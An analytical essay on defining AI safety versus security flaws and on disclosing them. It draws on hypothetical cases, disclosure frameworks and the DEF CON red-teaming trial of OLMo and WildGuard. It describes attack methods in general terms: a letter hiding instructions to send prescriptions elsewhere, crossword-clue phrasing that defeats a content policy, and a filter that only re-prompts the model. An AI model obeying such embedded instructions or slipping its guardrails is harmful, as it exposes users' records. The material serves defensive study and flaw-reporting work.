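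The leaked prescription is clearly a safety flaw under their criterion, because nobody attacked anything. This classification is consistent but odd, since keeping records secret is among the oldest jobs in information security. A company that routed reports strictly by intent would send this one to specialists in unreliable models rather than specialists in database access.

The teenager's prank is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues associate safety with non-malicious failures and security with deliberate attempts to subvert a system, and the prank is both deliberate and non-malicious. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) acknowledges this grey area, noting that casual users sometimes give a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and that the results can still be harmful.

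Lin and colleagues list the prevention of intentional misuse under security, which would include the fraudster's scheme. But their formal definition requires an attack on the system's data, algorithms or operations, so it doesn't cover the fraudster, who attacks pensioners without altering the translation program. Deceiving the car with a painted lane marking is an attack on the system, so the car's susceptibility to it is a security flaw. The crash is still a safety failure in their terms, as it would be if a hacker had taken over the steering.

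### Which way the harm runs

Some engineers instead distinguish the two by the direction of harm. According to Zhao's *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All Anquan Is the Same*, 2026), safety in critical systems such as aircraft flight control traditionally concerns harm the system does to its environment, and security concerns harm the environment does to the system. Zhao takes this criterion from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), which applies experience with such systems to AI. Zhao presents it as a concise view, not a complete definition.

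One advantage is that the classification doesn't depend on the teenager's motive. Her prompt acts on the chatbot from outside and disables a rule it should follow, so this is a security flaw whether she is malicious or bored. The fraudster's case is also clear. It is a safety problem because the fraud harms the pensioners without harming the translation program, although Lin and colleagues favour the opposite classification. Qi and colleagues agree that malicious use directly conflicts with the aim of AI safety, which is to stop AI systems from causing harm.

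The painted lane marking involves both safety and security, because the surroundings mislead the car and the car then injures its passenger. Zhao regards such sequences as normal in complex systems, citing a cyberattack that makes a train's brakes fail or a medical device deliver the wrong dose. Making a machine safer can also make it less secure, as when engineers add a remote diagnostic connection or an emergency maintenance password that gives an attacker a new way in.

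Whether the prescription leak is a safety flaw depends on what counts as the system. If the record belongs to the customer, who is outside the system, the chatbot has harmed its surroundings and the leak is a safety flaw. If the record is part of the system, the harm stays inside the system and has no direction. Bloomfield and Rushby put "What is the system?" first among their four key questions, and nobody can apply the criterion without answering it.

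The same difficulty arises with the discharge letter that hides an instruction to send a customer's prescriptions to an outside address. If the system is only the language model, the letter harms the model, which is a security problem, and the model then harms the customer, which is a safety problem. If the system is the whole service, including the customer's stored records, the letter harms the system and the loss occurs inside it, so an engineer could reasonably call the whole incident a security problem.

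People who use the direction criterion often consider intent as well. Qi and colleagues describe security as protecting a system from *malicious* external actors. By this definition, a flood that destroys the pharmacy's server isn't a security problem, even though the surroundings have harmed the system. Zhao likewise lists environmental disturbances as a source of safety risk, which is sensible engineering but doesn't follow from direction alone.

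Keeping intent and direction apart shows exactly where they conflict:

| | The system harms its surroundings | The surroundings harm the system |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The chatbot invents a dose: safety by both criteria | A flood destroys the server: safety by intent, security by direction |
| Deliberate act | The fraudster writes his letters: security by intent, safety by direction | A thief copies the database: security by both criteria |

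A safety engineer and a security engineer can use different criteria and still classify invented doses and stolen databases the same way. If they discussed only those cases, they could work together for years before a flood or a fraudster revealed the difference.

*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) aims to make hidden differences of this kind explicit. It reviews existing definitions of safety and security, then compares how people use the words in the power grid, in nuclear power generation, and in telecommunications and data networks, and finds both inconsistencies and overlaps. This counts against one argument for the intent criterion. Lin and colleagues say that the two words have well-established meanings in engineering, where security refers to intentional harm, and propose using those meanings for AI. Many engineers do use the words that way. For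 instance, *The Conceptual and Scientific Demarcation of Security in Contrast to Safety* (Jore, 2017) connects the growing academic interest in security with protection from terrorism, espionage and other malicious crimes. But if usage already varies between fields such as nuclear power and telecommunications, AI developers can't settle the distinction by adopting the meanings used in engineering.

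### Which property is lost

The property criterion compares safety, as freedom from intolerable risk of harm, with the three properties that information security protects. It does not consider the culprit or the direction. Qi and colleagues explain what the three properties mean for an AI system. Confidentiality covers training data, users' conversations and the hidden instructions that a company gives its model. Integrity means that the system performs its intended function without unauthorised manipulation, and that nobody alters its data without permission. An attacker can damage availability by flooding the system with dummy requests or by sending inputs that use as much computing power as possible.

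Under the property criterion, the leaked prescription is a security flaw because confidentiality is lost, even though nobody tried to take it. Most security teams would probably expect this result. But the criterion also doesn't distinguish noise from Eve. Both change 15 milligrams to 75, so both damage the integrity of the message, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer an authentication code to a checksum.

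The fraudster takes no secrets, corrupts nothing and leaves the translation program available to everyone else. The fraud could therefore involve a safety flaw only if the pensioners' losses count as harm. Stolen savings, like the neighbour's lost job, fit ISO/IEC Guide 51's definition of harm badly. On a strict reading of both the safety and security definitions, the fraud involves neither kind of flaw. Lin and colleagues' broader phrase, "harmful outcomes", would include these losses.

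What the teenager broke depends on whether a chatbot's guardrail, the training and filters that make it refuse certain requests, has an integrity of its own. Qi and colleagues argue that it does, in reply to critics who saw little point in worrying about jailbreaks because the bomb-making instructions a jailbroken model produced were naive and impractical. They say that, from a security perspective, an attacker who gets past the guardrail has already caused a security failure, however useless the instructions are. They add that studying these failures early prepares developers for more capable models, whose output may be more dangerous.

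This is a reasonable argument for research on jailbreaks, and it doesn't depend on how harmful the models of 2024 were. It works less well as a way of sorting flaws, because a developer can write a rule against almost anything. If every rule is part of the guardrail and every breach damages the guardrail's integrity, the security team becomes responsible for enforcing all of them, even a ban on rude poems. If the team protects only some rules, it has to choose them by some principle other than confidentiality, integrity and availability.

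Whether the painted lane marking exposes a security flaw depends on what integrity means. The car's camera has recorded the paint accurately and its stored data is correct, so the information is intact, and no secret has leaked. The chapter *Integrity*, which deals with safety-related systems, points out that some computer systems do more than hold information. A control system also acts, so its cybersecurity requires that nobody subverts its behaviour. If integrity includes behaviour, the attacker has damaged it and the car has both a safety flaw and a security flaw. If integrity applies only to information, the car has only a safety flaw, despite the obvious attack.

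The table sets the results side by side.

| Case | By intent | By direction | By property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription leaks with no attacker | Safety | Safety, or no answer if the record is part of the system | Security |
| Teenager gets a limerick | Unclear: deliberate but not malicious | Security | Security if the guardrail has integrity; otherwise no answer |
| Fraudster uses a working translator | Security, though the formal definition doesn't cover it | Safety | Safety if lost savings count as harm; otherwise no answer |
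| Painted marking injures a passenger | Security | Both | Safety, and also security if integrity includes behaviour |

No case is classified the same way under all three criteria. The intent criterion works best for choosing a defence, as Alice's message shows. The direction criterion helps trace how an attack leads to an injury, and the property criterion helps describe a loss whose cause is still unknown. Someone who reports a flaw could give the facts relevant to all three criteria without choosing a label, but a company with separate safety and security teams still has to decide which team opens the report.

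### Why one team's methods are not enough

Qi and colleagues think people can act before this disagreement is settled. They mainly recommend that people who manage AI risks explicitly include both safety and security objectives, whatever definitions they prefer. This is partly because a safety engineer can usually treat accidents as a matter of probability, while an attacker looks for an improbable failure and then causes it repeatedly.

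Suppose one question in a million makes the pharmacy's chatbot reveal a stranger's record, and customers ask 10,000 questions a day. An accidental leak will occur about once every 100 days, but an attacker who discovers the right wording can cause a leak every time they type it. The safety engineer wants to minimise the average loss, E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)], where *θ* is the model's settings and *x* is a question people ordinarily ask. The security engineer wants to minimise max *L*(*θ*, *x*), the loss from the worst question an attacker could find, which can be very high even when the average loss is very low.

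This explains why people can disagree about whether the same guardrail works. According to Qi and colleagues, training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, even though determined users can get around it. They make the same point about watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify text or images as the work of an AI system. A watermark can help honest people recognise machine-made material, but a forger who knows enough about the system can remove it, for instance by rewording the text. A law that requires watermarks may therefore achieve a safety purpose but fail at a security one.

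Safety and security sometimes conflict. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, makes the model harder to attack but can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the developers of the pharmacy's chatbot used this method to stop leaks, they would have to check that the chatbot still answered honest customers as well as before. Hospitals face a simpler version of this conflict, because a password that protects a patient's records can also delay a doctor in an emergency.

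An argument that a system is safe can also fail because of an attack that its authors never considered. Zhao describes a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs an update that changes how readily the car recognises an object. The hazard analysis may have been sound for the software the makers shipped, but the car no longer runs that software. Engineers who practise "security-informed safety" say that "if it is not secure, it is not safe", but Zhao warns against taking this to mean that safety and security are the same thing. The attack is a security problem that defeats a safety argument, and reviewers who can distinguish security from safety are more likely to ask for evidence about the signature check.

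Leaving security implicit can cause trouble outside AI, as the regulation of medical devices shows. According to Qi and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for device safety when, in 2014, it had to issue guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Legislation followed in 2022. This history supports their position better than their count of words in a 2023 report on Meta's Llama 2 models, where "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times. The count shows which word the developers preferred, but someone could discuss jailbreaks at length without writing "security". Qi and colleagues also checked the five uses, though, and none concerned the security of AI.

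The classification may also affect who is liable for harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company could be liable if it installed no guardrails and its model caused harm. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately defeated the guardrails, a court might decide that the user had broken the causal link between the company and the harm. They are cautious because American law on liability for AI was unsettled and there was no agreed standard for protecting language models against such attacks.

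### The words in public use

Official documents don't use a single criterion. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, as Lin and colleagues quote it, counts preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. It limits security to resilience against technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. The fraudster with the translation program is a safety concern in the report and a security concern for Lin and colleagues because they define the terms differently. Lin and colleagues trace the broad use of "safety" to early debates about hypothetical, very powerful AI systems, when the aim was to protect humanity from the technology and few people were thinking about ordinary criminals.

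Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published its own definitions in December 2025. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as the discipline of ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently, and in line with human values. The security definition mostly lists properties, and it adds accountability because AI agents increasingly act with a person's permissions and little supervision. The safety definition describes good behaviour and doesn't mention harm.

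The pharmacy's wrong dose is a safety problem under Cisco's definitions because the chatbot is unreliable. The accidental leak is harder to classify. Chang and colleagues say they draw on the principle of confidentiality, but their definition of security does not mention it, and a chatbot that volunteers a prescription has not obviously been used without authorisation. The two definitions also overlap. If an AI agent cancels a customer's order and leaves no record of why, it has failed on accountability, which Cisco places under security, and on transparency, which it places under safety. This overlap is manageable for Cisco because a single framework covers both subjects. A company that used the same definitions to divide work between two departments would probably have more disputes about which department was responsible.

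The British government announced its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Zhao reports that the government put national security and criminal misuse at the centre of the renamed institute's mission, and takes the change as proof that "safety" and "security" are not interchangeable in English.

The renaming is weaker evidence than Zhao suggests. The international report published only a month earlier counted criminal misuse as "safety", so the same subject was called both safety and security at nearly the same time. The new name fits the intent criterion, which makes deliberate misuse a security matter. It fits the direction criterion poorly, although Qi and colleagues had found the institute's earlier definitions compatible with that criterion. "Security" in the new name also suggests national security, which concerns threats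 to a country and not only to a computer system.

In 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". The institute's original scope had been contentious. Qi and colleagues describe a National AI Advisory Committee panel where some speakers objected to expanding the definition of AI safety, while others replied that the institute couldn't meet its safety objectives without a broader scope.

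### Languages with one word

In many languages, one ordinary word means both safety and security: *Sicherheit* in German, *seguridad* in Spanish, *säkerhet* in Swedish, *anquan* in Chinese and *bezopasnost* in Russian. Speakers can still explain the difference, but they need a longer phrase.

French has a second word, *sûreté*, but it doesn't help much because people haven't agreed on what it separates from *sécurité*. Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, complains that *sécurité* translates both "safety" and "security" and confuses even well-informed readers. Schön separates the two subjects by whether someone intends to harm, but the longer labels Schön records, *sécurité innocuité* (harmlessness) and *sécurité confidentialité*, name the property at stake instead. The French summary of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security*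 divides the words differently again, using *sécurité* for risks intrinsic to dangerous industries and *sûreté* for external threats.

Chinese technical terms often distinguish safety from security by adding another word to *anquan*. Functional safety, the field of IEC 61508, is *gongneng anquan*, and cybersecurity is *wangluo anquan*. But the general terms "AI safety" and "AI security" both translate to the same phrase. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word already used in protective security and diplomacy, for security. Laws and standards would keep their official names. Zhao concedes that these names are entrenched and that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term, but replies that "firewall" was once an architectural term.

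Zhao argues that a shared word makes reviewers more likely to overlook a threat, but supports this with the imagined case of the car's software update rather than a comparison of real reviews. Chinese engineers already know the difference, as Zhao says, and context will often make the meaning clear. The argument is more convincing for databases and forms, where a search for *anquan* returns results about both safety and security, and nobody is there to explain which one the author meant.

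Using one word for both safety and security can also cause trouble in negotiations. Qi and colleagues describe how, when the United States considered helping other countries protect their nuclear weapons, it often found safety techniques easier to share than security techniques, which could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Negotiators working in Chinese or Russian had to specify which of the two was on offer. An international agreement on "AI safety" could run into the same problem if one government thinks the term includes attacks and another expects a treaty about accidents. Zhao recommends that technical writers put the English word in brackets the first time they use the Chinese one.

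## Should breaking a policy count as a flaw when nobody means harm?

The pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose is a flaw under a definition based on policy violations, but not under one that requires an attacker or at least an exploit. There is a good case for counting it as a flaw, but only if people other than the developer have a say in the policy, and if reports of unreliable behaviour include evidence of how often it happens.

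### From security policy to model card

Defining a problem by the policy it breaks is an idea from security. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability by the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy, and its definition already does not mention an attacker. The definition is narrow because it covers only security policies.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, replace the security policy with the developer's own account of the system. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour of a model that is "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". "Intent" means the purpose the developer states for the system, including its audience and expected performance, and does not refer to a user's motives. "Scope" means the system's boundaries, including its known limitations. Developers record both in a model card, a document that describes what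 a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails.

Cattell and colleagues wanted a new term because many serious reports of bias do not meet the usual definition of a vulnerability. Suppose an image generator draws nearly every surgeon as a man. It has leaked no data and nobody has attacked it. But if its developer promised images "free of demographic bias", as one of Cattell and colleagues' sample mission statements does, the pictures contradict that promise, and a user can report the contradiction.

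Longpre and colleagues went back to CERT/CC's sentence and widened the policy beyond security, to safety and other undesirable effects. They credit the definition jointly to Cattell and colleagues, to Walshe and Simpson (2022), and to their own 2025 paper, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Despite the shared credit, Cattell and colleagues' wording gives a different result from Longpre and colleagues' when a developer knows about a harmful behaviour and has publicly acknowledged it.

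### When the developer documents the harm

Suppose the pharmacy adds a line to its chatbot's model card: "The assistant sometimes invents doses for uncommon medicines, and we have no plans to correct this." The next day, the chatbot gives a customer an invented dose.

Cattell and colleagues would probably not count this as a flaw, because the behaviour is no longer unexpected and falls within the documented limitations. They say the scope section is mainly meant to exclude known issues that the vendor does not intend to resolve, or cannot resolve, within the next year. One of their sample entries describes a language model with no protections and declares prompt injections out of scope.

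For Longpre and colleagues, the same answer can still be a flaw because the policy can be implicit. Customers expect a pharmacy to get doses right, and a sentence in a technical document doesn't obviously cancel that expectation. The pharmacy could argue that the sentence changes what a user can reasonably expect. That argument is fair for a hospital engineer who compared several model cards before choosing a model, but much less convincing for a patient who has never heard of a model card.

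Cattell and colleagues' version has practical advantages. Testers can find out in advance which reports the vendor will reject, and the vendor doesn't receive the same complaint repeatedly. It also allows for models with different purposes. They contrast Meta's Llama 2, which has an extensive model card, with a model that the French company Mistral released as a base for other developers to adapt, and whose card says little. The same rude reply could be a flaw in one model but not the other.

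Cattell and colleagues also propose a "common use" clause for general-purpose models. If enough people use a model for something its card omits, the developer adds that use to the card and accepts reports about it. They leave the threshold blank, as X% of users or Y deployments. The clause deals with uses the developer failed to foresee, so it is less clear that it would help with a harm the developer foresaw and excluded. An adjudication panel could still decide that a problem outside the scope deserves public disclosure because of its potential impact. The public would then learn about the invented doses, even though nobody would have classified them as a flaw.

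Longpre and colleagues' wording seems better for harms like the wrong dose. Documenting the problem lets more people know about the danger, but it doesn't make the chatbot any less likely to invent a dose.

### Why motive is a poor test

A flaw report usually contains a prompt and an output, and neither shows why someone typed the prompt. A question about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed could come from a careful cleaner or a poisoner. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), which describes how a panel judged reports about a language model, notes that the harmfulness of an answer sometimes depended on the user's state of mind, and that refusing could be wrong if the user's purpose was benign. If a flaw existed only when the user was malicious, a developer often couldn't tell from its own records whether its system had one.

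This also shows that some judgements still depend on intent even when the definition leaves it out. To decide whether an answer was harmful, the panel sometimes had to imagine the person who asked. But it could imagine a typical user, which is easier than proving what a particular user wanted.

Ordinary users also get hurt. McGregor and colleagues cite two cases from the AI Incident Database in which lawyers submitted court briefs containing case law that a language model had made up. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the court, though nobody had attacked the models. Under a definition that requires an attacker, the models would have had no flaw to report beforehand.

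Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, give some idea of how much a narrow definition would miss. They compared AI vendors' disclosure policies with 320 incidents from the same database, which they had linked to 47 of those vendors. Most of the incidents concerned content safety, while the vendors and academic researchers tended to address technical vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that technical security covers only part of the recorded harm. It doesn't establish how much of the rest was accidental, because a content-safety incident can also involve malice, as when someone forges a video of a politician. The database also probably over-represents newsworthy cases, since it depends on what journalists, users and researchers submit.

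Piao and colleagues also describe a view within security that how a failure happens matters less than whether it violates a security property. If a command leaks sensitive data, it doesn't matter whether it exploited a database's query language or a language model. If motive doesn't matter either, this view amounts to the property criterion, under which the accidental leak counts as a flaw. Anyone who wants to count the wrong dose too still has to argue that safety policies also matter.

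Another reason to ignore motive is that one repair can prevent both accidents and attacks. If the pharmacy's database checked each customer's login, it would stop a thief and also stop the chatbot from greeting one customer with another's prescription. A security team that rejected a report of the accidental greeting because it involved no attacker would delay a repair that also keeps attackers out. But not every repair does both. A reliable table of doses would help honest customers, yet might do little against a user who feeds the chatbot fake regulatory updates, as Mindgard did with Doctronic's chatbot. Shared repairs are a reason to accept both kinds of report in one place, even if different people then have to work on them.

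### What a team gains by requiring an exploit

A security team that accepts only reports of exploitable damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability can quickly reject a complaint about a tasteless poem. Piao and colleagues found that vendors most consistently accept vulnerabilities defined by security goals, and most commonly exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations (facts that a model makes up).

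Requiring damage limits a team's work more than requiring an attacker does. A chatbot's wrong answer about a dose counts as "exploitable" once a reporter suggests that a poisoner could send his victim to the chatbot for advice. A team that wanted a short list of reports would therefore need to specify which losses count, and it would then gain little by also asking about motive.

Experience with disclosure is a better argument for the narrower definition. Cattell and colleagues, who want a separate process for AI, describe about 30 years of practice in disclosing software vulnerabilities. Security teams have reference numbers for vulnerabilities, standard names for the affected products, a shared list of weaknesses and a numerical scale of severity. Someone who reports a biased hiring model has no equivalent that the whole field accepts. But software security didn't start with all of these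 tools. The CVE system for numbering vulnerabilities dates from 1999 and was in use for years before the standard names, weakness list and severity scale became formal in the mid-2000s.

Coordinated disclosure is also designed for flaws that an adversary could exploit, so the parties keep quiet until there is a fix. Secrecy makes little sense for the wrong dose, because there is no attacker to hide it from and customers would be safer if the pharmacy warned them immediately. So even people who call both problems flaws have a good reason to handle them on different timetables.

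Software vulnerabilities are also easier to fix than model flaws. An engineer can usually correct the code and confirm that the attack no longer works. Cattell and colleagues point out that fixing a model may involve retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and that a model lacks distinct exploited and unexploited states. Many models run as online services whose versions users can't see, so a tester whose prompt stops working may not know whether the developer fixed the problem or the model merely changed.

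The lack of a discrete fix is a serious difficulty, but it comes from the model, not from the absence of an attacker. Prompt injection involves an attacker and has no discrete fix either, so a company that accepted only flaws with discrete fixes would have to exclude many attacks along with the accidents.

### Who writes the rule

If a flaw means anything that contradicts the model card, a developer can avoid flaws by promising little. The pharmacy could describe its chatbot as "for general interest only" and reject every report about doses.

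Cattell and colleagues respond by asking for the card to also include a mission statement and as many precise measures of performance as possible. Their example is a promise that a program for detecting malicious software will have, for each customer with more than 100 devices, a false positive rate (harmless files flagged) of 0.001 and a false negative rate (malicious files missed) of 0.1. A customer can check those numbers but could not check a promise of "industry-leading protection".

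They also want the card to cover the complete system. A developer can disclose in a language model's card that the model on its own may produce hate speech. If the developer then sells the model with a filter and states that the product blocks hate speech, a user who gets hate speech from the product has found a violation. The developer can't dismiss the user's report by citing the disclosure about the model.

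The other safeguard is an independent adjudication panel, because Cattell and colleagues don't think a vendor alone should decide whether a problem exists. In their process, the vendor first checks that the examples in a report support its claim, then decides whether the behaviour is within the scope and contradicts the intent. If the vendor rejects the report for any reason, the submitter can appeal to the panel. The panel can examine confidential data that the vendor won't show the submitter, so the two sides can settle the matter without a public dispute. Cattell and colleagues expect most reports never to reach the panel, as happens with disputes in the CVE system.

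The panel would help most when a vendor denies breaking a clear promise. It would help less when the vendor has promised nothing, because apart from common uses, the panel mainly compares behaviour with the card. Cattell and colleagues also leave vendors to implement the process. They think vendors will want to hear about problems early, which is plausible for problems a vendor can fix, but less so for expensive ones it would prefer not to acknowledge.

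Longpre and colleagues' implied policies offer some protection, since a developer can't delete what its customers expect. But implied policies can be very vague. McGregor and colleagues' panel had to consider material that is illegal or taboo in some cultures and celebrated in others, such as certain depictions of religious figures. It is hard to say what implied policy on such pictures would apply to a chatbot's users everywhere.

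Writing the policy down does not always solve this. Cattell and colleagues discuss the models that Facebook uses against hate speech, spam and harassment. The rulebook is so intricate that an outsider can't easily tell a broken rule from an understandable mistake by the moderation system. Someone can write a damning report about a system that works properly, and the company can dismiss a valid report by insisting that the system is operating within normal parameters. Written aims can also conflict. A platform may promise to treat political groups equally and to remove harassment, and then find that one group harasses people far more often than another.

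Longpre and Appel propose that each report list the policies the flaw violates. This would make vague complaints easier to discuss. If a user writes, "The chatbot gave my mother twice the proper dose, and a pharmacy should give correct doses," the pharmacy can accept or dispute that rule. Listing a policy doesn't produce agreement where people want different things, however, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that defining a reportable flaw involves normative choices about how an AI system should behave.

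Security specialists can work with implied policies partly because many of the expectations are uncontroversial. Hardly anyone thinks that strangers should read a patient's records. The expectation that doses be correct is similarly uncontroversial. For contested subjects such as political balance, a developer or panel would have to set a rule before anyone could fairly accuse a model of breaking it.

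### How many mistakes make a flaw

Users know that even a good model makes mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter as an example. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use. Thousands of missed emails might only lead the vendor to update its training data. But if someone finds an easy way to get any message past the filter, the vendor may have to change how the filter works. Developers also consider some outputs unacceptable even once.

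For cases between these extremes, someone has to measure how often the bad outputs appear. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about a model's outputs include this frequency for relevant prompts. Cattell and colleagues would let a vendor reject a report on statistical grounds or request more data, and the submitter could appeal.

Suppose a developer states in its model card that its customer service model breaks the content policy in 1% of ordinary conversations. A tester draws 300 prompts at random from the kind of conversation the card describes, runs each once in a fresh session, and finds 9 violations.

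If the card is right, she should expect about 3 violations, since 300 × 0.01 = 3. She could have found more by bad luck, so the useful number is the probability of finding 9 or more when the true rate is 1%. With *X* as the number of violations, this is

P(*X* ≥ 9) = 1 − [P(*X* = 0) + P(*X* = 1) + … + P(*X* = 8)],

where P(*X* = *k*) = C(300, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(300 − *k*), and C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts from 300. The answer is about 0.0036, or 0.4%. A model that met its stated rate would produce a result this bad only about once in 280 such tests, so the tester has good evidence that the card is wrong.

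She has weaker evidence about the true rate. She observed 3%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.4% to 5.6%. If she had found only 5 violations, she would have had little to report, because a model with a true rate of 1% would produce 5 or more about 18% of the time.

The calculation assumes that, if the card is right, each prompt has a 1% chance of causing a violation, so the result doesn't hold if she picked prompts because they were likely to fail. Suppose she spent a week hunting for prompts that broke the policy and then mixed 9 of them with 291 harmless ones. She would still have 9 violations in 300, but that rate would depend on how many harmless prompts she added, not on how often ordinary conversations cause violations. Nine rewordings of one bad prompt would also be little better as evidence than a single failure, because they would probably all fail for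 the same reason.

Reporting only the striking results is also misleading, even if every tester is honest about the prompts. If 100 people each ran the same test on a model with a true violation rate of 1%, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one of them found 9 or more violations. If only that person filed a report, the vendor would see a result that a single test had only a 0.4% chance of producing, and might take it as proof that the true rate was higher than 1%. To judge the report, the vendor would need to know about the other 99 tests.

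Prompts chosen to fail can still show that a model is vulnerable to deliberate attempts to break its policy. Suppose a tester finds that the model ignores its policy when a request is phrased as a crossword clue. She could write down the method, apply it to 300 new requests and count the failures. If it worked 240 times, she would have shown that anyone who knew the method could usually defeat the policy. The developer's figure for ordinary conversations might still be correct, but the developer could no longer claim that the model resists deliberate attacks.

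Statistics also don't determine how much error is acceptable. If a developer promises no demographic bias and allows no margin of error, even a tiny deviation violates the card on a strict reading. Cattell and colleagues say a panel might decline to recognise the violation if the error is within industry standards. That is sensible, but the panel would then be applying a policy the developer never wrote.

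### If some prompt always gets through

Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, raises a more general problem with treating every possible violation as a flaw. According to a summary by NIST, where Vassilev is a senior scientist, the paper proves that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 work on the limits of what mathematicians can prove from a finite set of rules. A developer can add a guardrail for each prompt that gets through, but some other prompt will always defeat the enlarged set, although the proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding it.

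If a flaw is any condition that allows someone to break a policy, every model seems to be permanently flawed. The word would then be useless to a hospital choosing between two models.

Requiring an attacker doesn't avoid this problem. Vassilev's result is about adversarial prompts, so it implies that every model is permanently open to attack as well. It doesn't directly cover the wrong doses that honest customers receive, which the pharmacy can measure and may be able to make rarer. If anything, the result is a bigger problem for someone who defines flaws by attacks than for someone who also counts accidents.

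The difficulty is smaller in practice because people report particular behaviours that they can demonstrate. Some unknown prompt will defeat any filter, so that needs no report, but a report that a particular prompt defeats the filter in most attempts gives the developer something to work on. Similarly, Cattell and colleagues assume that software vendors can't eliminate every vulnerability before release, and treat this as the reason to have a disclosure process. A list of known vulnerabilities is useful even though everyone assumes it is incomplete.

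Vassilev's practical advice also fits this approach. It is to search constantly for new adversarial prompts, update the guardrails regularly, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. A developer who accepts this should avoid promising in a model card that a model will never explain how to make a weapon. The developer could instead report how long skilled testers tried to get such an explanation and how often they succeeded, which another team could check.

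### The trial at DEF CON

In August 2024, hackers tried out Cattell and colleagues' approach at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. They looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, while a separate model, WildGuard, screened requests and responses for harmful content. McGregor and colleagues, who include two of the three people who proposed the approach, report that 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports over two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

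To win money, a participant had to convince a panel that the model's documentation needed to change. The panel considered whether the problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. The organisers had deliberately claimed more in the card than OLMo could deliver, including that it supported all common uses of a language model. A company that had to pay for each contradiction would have good reason to write a more modest card, so the event is little evidence of whether developers would hold themselves to demanding promises.

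It also didn't fully test the independent panel, because the judges came from OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute, and its partner in OLMo's safety programme, the UL Research Institutes. Volunteers took the participants' side and helped them improve their reports, but did not make the decisions.

Most participants tried to get past the guardrails, and many disputes were about how much evidence this required. The judges returned most submissions at the first review stage because the problem was not significant enough. The most common reason for rejection was that the report demonstrated a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic. One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the security engineer, submitted a series of single prompts that produced harmful answers. In ordinary security work, one working exploit can be enough. The judges thought he might only have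 picked unlucky examples, and he was frustrated when they turned him down.

During the first day the judges introduced bounties of $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures. The smaller bounty kept people interested, but it also encouraged them to produce jailbreaks in bulk. At the end of the day the judges stopped paying $50 for single-prompt jailbreaks, which frustrated the engineer again. After several discussions with the panel, he worked out more systematic demonstrations and finished with $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues conclude that vendors should focus on systematic violations of the model card but offer limited recognition for single examples. They doubt the engineer would have persisted without the early $50 payments.

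The organisers dealt with selective evidence by recording every prompt and response, so participants couldn't hide the attempts that had gone well for OLMo. Spot checks found several submissions in which the participant's argument didn't match the data.

The judges also discovered that WildGuard was less strict than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo again with extra instructions to refuse instead of blocking the answer, and OLMo could still answer. The participants didn't know this, and many of their reports reflected how the two models were connected. Anyone comparing the results with documentation for OLMo alone could have blamed the wrong component, which supports Cattell and colleagues' demand for a card that covers the complete system.

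Reviewing 200 reports was a lot of work, and McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. The judges needed legal experts for some reports, and for others had to find out whether a chemical formula described something dangerous or illegal. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer who isn't prepared to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse such requests. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but only if the model refuses. If the pharmacy merely announced that its chatbot was not for questions about doses, customers would probably keep asking and getting answers.

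The clearest case without an attacker came from a participant with a background in policy research, who showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card could be read as endorsing this use, though other documentation, which the participants hadn't seen, already ruled it out. The panel responded by changing the model card to exclude legal advice.

McGregor and colleagues say that this change makes it substantially less likely that responsible users will repeat the harm done by the invented court citations. They give no measurement of the effect, which depends on lawyers reading the card. The model didn't change, so OLMo could presumably still invent a court case for anyone who asked. Under Cattell and colleagues' definition, the invented case would now be a documented limitation, but a lawyer could still report it as a flaw under Longpre and colleagues'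 definition.

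## Which AI problems receive a CVE identifier?

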